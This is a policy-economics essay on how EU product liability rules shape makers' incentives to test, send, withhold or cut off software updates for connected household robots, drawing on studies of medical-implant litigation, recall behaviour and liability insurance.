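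| What the maker pays for | Send without extra testing | Send after extra testing | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm after the sale | Gains €100,000 | Gains €50,000 | €0 |
| Only harm its updates cause | Loses €100,000 | Loses €30,000 | €0 |
| Harm from its updates and from missing updates | Loses €100,000 | Loses €30,000 | Loses €1,000,000 |

Society as a whole does best if the company tests the update and sends it. That costs €250,000 in work and €80,000 in injuries, compared with €1 million in injuries if the company does nothing.

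A company with no liability after the sale sends the update untested, because testing only adds to its costs. If it must pay for harm caused by its updates but not for harm caused by their absence, its cheapest choice is not to update, and 50 people are scalded, which in this example is worse than having no liability at all. American tort law can come close to this, since it holds companies liable for running a recall badly but seldom requires them to run one.

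The EU directive also makes companies liable for missing updates. This adds €1 million to the company's cost of doing nothing, so it now tests the update and sends it. Wagner (2024) therefore reads the directive as containing an implied duty to update, and is puzzled by the denial of such a duty in recital 51. Industry groups that want to keep liability for bad updates but drop it for missing ones would be asking for the worst of the three rules.

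More updates don't necessarily make products safer, though, because a company that can repair a product later has less reason to make it safe before selling it. In *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2012) use a theoretical model to show that as liability rises, a firm's investment in safety before the sale can first increase and then fall, as the firm relies more on later repairs. Over-the-air updates make later repairs much cheaper, so the problem may be worse for software than for the products economists had in mind.

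### When a repair attracts claims

Many injured people never claim, often because they don't know that a product was to blame. A recall can make the cause clear and prompt them to sue. Before Bayer recalled its cholesterol drug Baycol, nobody had sued over it, and within a year of the recall there were close to 15,000 lawsuits. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, models this effect. Because a recall is in effect an admission of fault, heavier liability can lead a manufacturer to recall products less often and later than it should, and to do less research into their risks.

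The same could happen with the robots. Suppose they have already scalded 20 people, who all blamed themselves. The update's release notes mention the new kettles, and all 20 claim, which costs the company €400,000. Adding the €30,000 from the table brings the cost of sending the update to €430,000. If the company keeps quiet, 50 more people will be scalded, but perhaps only 20 of them will trace the accident to the robot, at a cost of €400,000. Keeping quiet is therefore €30,000 cheaper. If courts doubled the compensation for each scald, keeping quiet would be €110,000 cheaper.

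Making accidents easier to trace to the product reduces the incentive to stay silent. If 25 of the 50 could trace their accident to the robot, staying silent would cost the company €500,000, and it would send the update. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions may therefore do more to encourage updates than higher damages would. The example leaves out the risk of a scandal if a company hides a known danger.

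### Cutting the connection

The maker could also try to avoid liability by giving up its ability to update. Suppose the robots are six years old and the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum support period has ended. Newly discovered security weaknesses would cause €500,000 of harm a year if nobody fixed them, and updates costing €200,000 a year would prevent €400,000 of that. While the maker keeps control, it pays €300,000 a year, made up of €200,000 for updates and €100,000 for the remaining harm. If disconnecting the robots would end both costs, the maker would do so once its yearly profit from subscriptions and other services, before these costs, fell below €300,000, leaving its customers to suffer the full €500,000 of harm each year.

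A maker could end its control by deliberately disconnecting the robots, because the reason it can no longer supply updates doesn't matter under the directive's definition of control. But it would have to make updates impossible, for example by destroying the digital keys that the robots need to recognise its software. Dismissing its engineers wouldn't be enough, because it could hire others.

An injured owner would have a good answer in some cases, because the command that disconnects the robots is itself a change made by the maker. If it leaves them on the home network, where attackers can reach them but repairs can't, she can argue that this last change made them defective. The defence for later defects wouldn't then help the maker. Her argument would be weaker if the maker had taken the robot off the internet completely and left it in a safe state.

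A maker that disconnects a product is still liable for dangers that experts knew about on the day of disconnection, but it can no longer fix them. If one of these dangers scalds ten people in the eighth year, the maker owes €200,000. Owners who lose functions may also have claims under sales law. Makers therefore have the most reason to disconnect old products with few paying users and no known faults.

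### When suppliers left the implant market

The best evidence that liability can drive companies out of a market concerns medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar pattern. Large suppliers of polymers and silicone began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including the parts unrelated to jaws or breasts.

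Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using applications filed from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it more likely that the loss of suppliers, rather than weaker demand from patients, caused the decline.

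DuPont itself didn't invent less, because implants were a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, not counting any benefit from having fewer dangerous implants.

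Other studies have found the opposite effect. Galasso and Luo describe work by Viscusi and Moore on large American firms in the 1980s, in which firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. This is a correlation, and firms with inventive products may need more insurance. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo is more convincing. It found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who are less likely to be sued have less reason to buy safer equipment.

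### What lawsuits did to device makers

The implant study concerns suppliers, but the directive mainly targets the maker of the finished product. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average. During the lawsuits, these firms were about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product in the category the lawsuits concerned.

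The decline didn't spread to the firms' other products, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. The firms kept patenting at the same rate, but more of their patents concerned safety. Judging by reports of deaths and injuries, devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. So the lawsuits delayed new products but seem to have made them safer.

One explanation for the seven-year delay is Ben-Shahar's confession effect. A new design can help a plaintiff argue that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

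### From implants to software

Neither study measured updates. A new implant takes years to develop and doesn't help patients who already have the old one. A software update costs much less and can reduce the harm from every robot already sold, so the maker gains more from releasing one. One check in the lawsuit study comes somewhat closer to measuring updates, because it also counted significant design changes to the riskiest devices, and its results were similar. But a company might introduce fewer new robots while releasing more fixes for old ones, and a count of new products would show only the decline.

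The supplier problem probably carries over better. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to thousands of businesses may earn little from household robots, much as DuPont earned little from implants. If it faces large claims whenever a robot hurts someone, it could forbid customers from using the model in machines that move. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because the harm is hard to predict and many robot makers would be small firms that could go bankrupt and leave the supplier to pay.

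*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that making the AI provider liable for accidents raises the fees it charges customers but leaves investment in safety unchanged. If that is right, neither of the two predictions holds. But the model assumes that accident costs rise in proportion to sales, so the provider knows what to charge. DuPont and other suppliers left the market because they faced claims they couldn't price.

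Research on software itself mostly concerns publicity rather than liability. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) cites a study by Arora and colleagues which found that companies release repairs faster when someone discloses a weakness. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a field experiment in which Tang and Whinston found that publicly ranking organisations with poor security made them less negligent, and also improved some that weren't on the list. Software companies evidently respond to pressure after the sale. Whether they respond to the threat of compensation in the same way is a guess, because a company that suffers bad publicity only for being slow could also be penalised in a lawsuit for admitting the fault.

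### What insurers charge

Most producers wouldn't pay compensation themselves, because about 79 percent have product liability insurance, according to the Commission's impact assessment, though 31 percent of small firms don't. For an insured firm, liability affects updates mainly through the premium and the insurer's conditions. If the insurer charges careful and careless firms the same, liability gives them little incentive to test an update.

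Project DisCo, a technology industry website, warned that software developers would face excessive legal and insurance costs. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, attributes to the Commission an estimate that premiums would rise by 25 percent on average. For the options the Commission preferred, however, the assumptions in the impact assessment imply an average rise of 5.6 percent, and a rise of 13.5 percent for software developers.

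These percentages apply only to the part of a premium that covers strict liability, which the Commission estimates at 1 to 2 percent of the total. A software company that pays €10,000 a year for product liability insurance would therefore pay at most €27 more. An increase that small is unlikely to make a company leave the European market or test its updates more carefully.

The main text estimates that all producers together would pay an extra €4.35 million to €8.69 million a year for insurance, leaving out the effect of the easier rules on proof. An annex that includes those rules puts the extra cost at €18.7 million to €37.4 million, while people harmed by products would receive between €0.34 million and €65.67 million more. That last range is wide because the Commission knew so little. It had no reliable count of injuries caused by defective products, and it did not estimate how many the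 new rules would prevent.

The figures also date from 2022, before insurers had much experience with AI. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A maker whose insurer does this bears the whole risk, so it has much stronger reasons both to test its updates and to abandon a risky product.

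Insurers could reward good updates with lower premiums. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms hide what they learn from an incident so that it can't be used as evidence of negligence. There are already signs of this in cyber insurance. A robot maker that kept its findings secret would have trouble explaining to owners why they should install the repair.

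### Signs to look for after 2026

Makers have already disconnected products and left markets, but it isn't clear that liability was the reason. In April 2025 Google announced that its oldest Nest thermostats would lose support and their connection to the app that October. It also said it would launch no more Nest thermostats in Europe because heating systems there were too varied. The new directive doesn't cover the old thermostats, and Google ended support for American ones too. Before the reform, one company representative told the Commission that some non-EU makers might stop selling in the EU, but the Commission couldn't estimate how many.

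Longer support periods will be just as hard to interpret, because the Cyber Resilience Act's five-year minimum takes effect in December 2027. Cars would make a better test, since the liability directive covers them but the Act doesn't. If carmakers promise longer support in Europe than in the United States for the same model, liability is a plausible reason. For household products, the years after the minimum period matter most. If makers disconnected many products in the sixth year, that would support the prediction that they will try to escape control, especially if the same products stayed connected elsewhere.

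Researchers could learn more from how quickly makers repair a danger after discovering it, and how often they have to withdraw or correct an update, than from the number of updates. A careful maker might release one good update instead of four hasty ones. If liability works as the Commission hopes, repairs should arrive no later than before and fail less often. If makers fear that a repair will be taken as admitting a defect, repairs should slow down, especially for products that have already injured someone.

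Suppliers' contracts may give the earliest warning, because an AI company can change its terms in an afternoon, long before anyone has counted injuries or court cases. If several large model providers ban the use of their models in household machines sold in Europe but allow it in the United States, what happened with medical implants may be happening again.

The Commission's evaluation, due by December 2030, may miss most of liability's effect on updates. Under the plan in the impact assessment, it would rely on reported cases and on the impressions of businesses and consumers, neither of which would reveal an update that a maker decided not to send.
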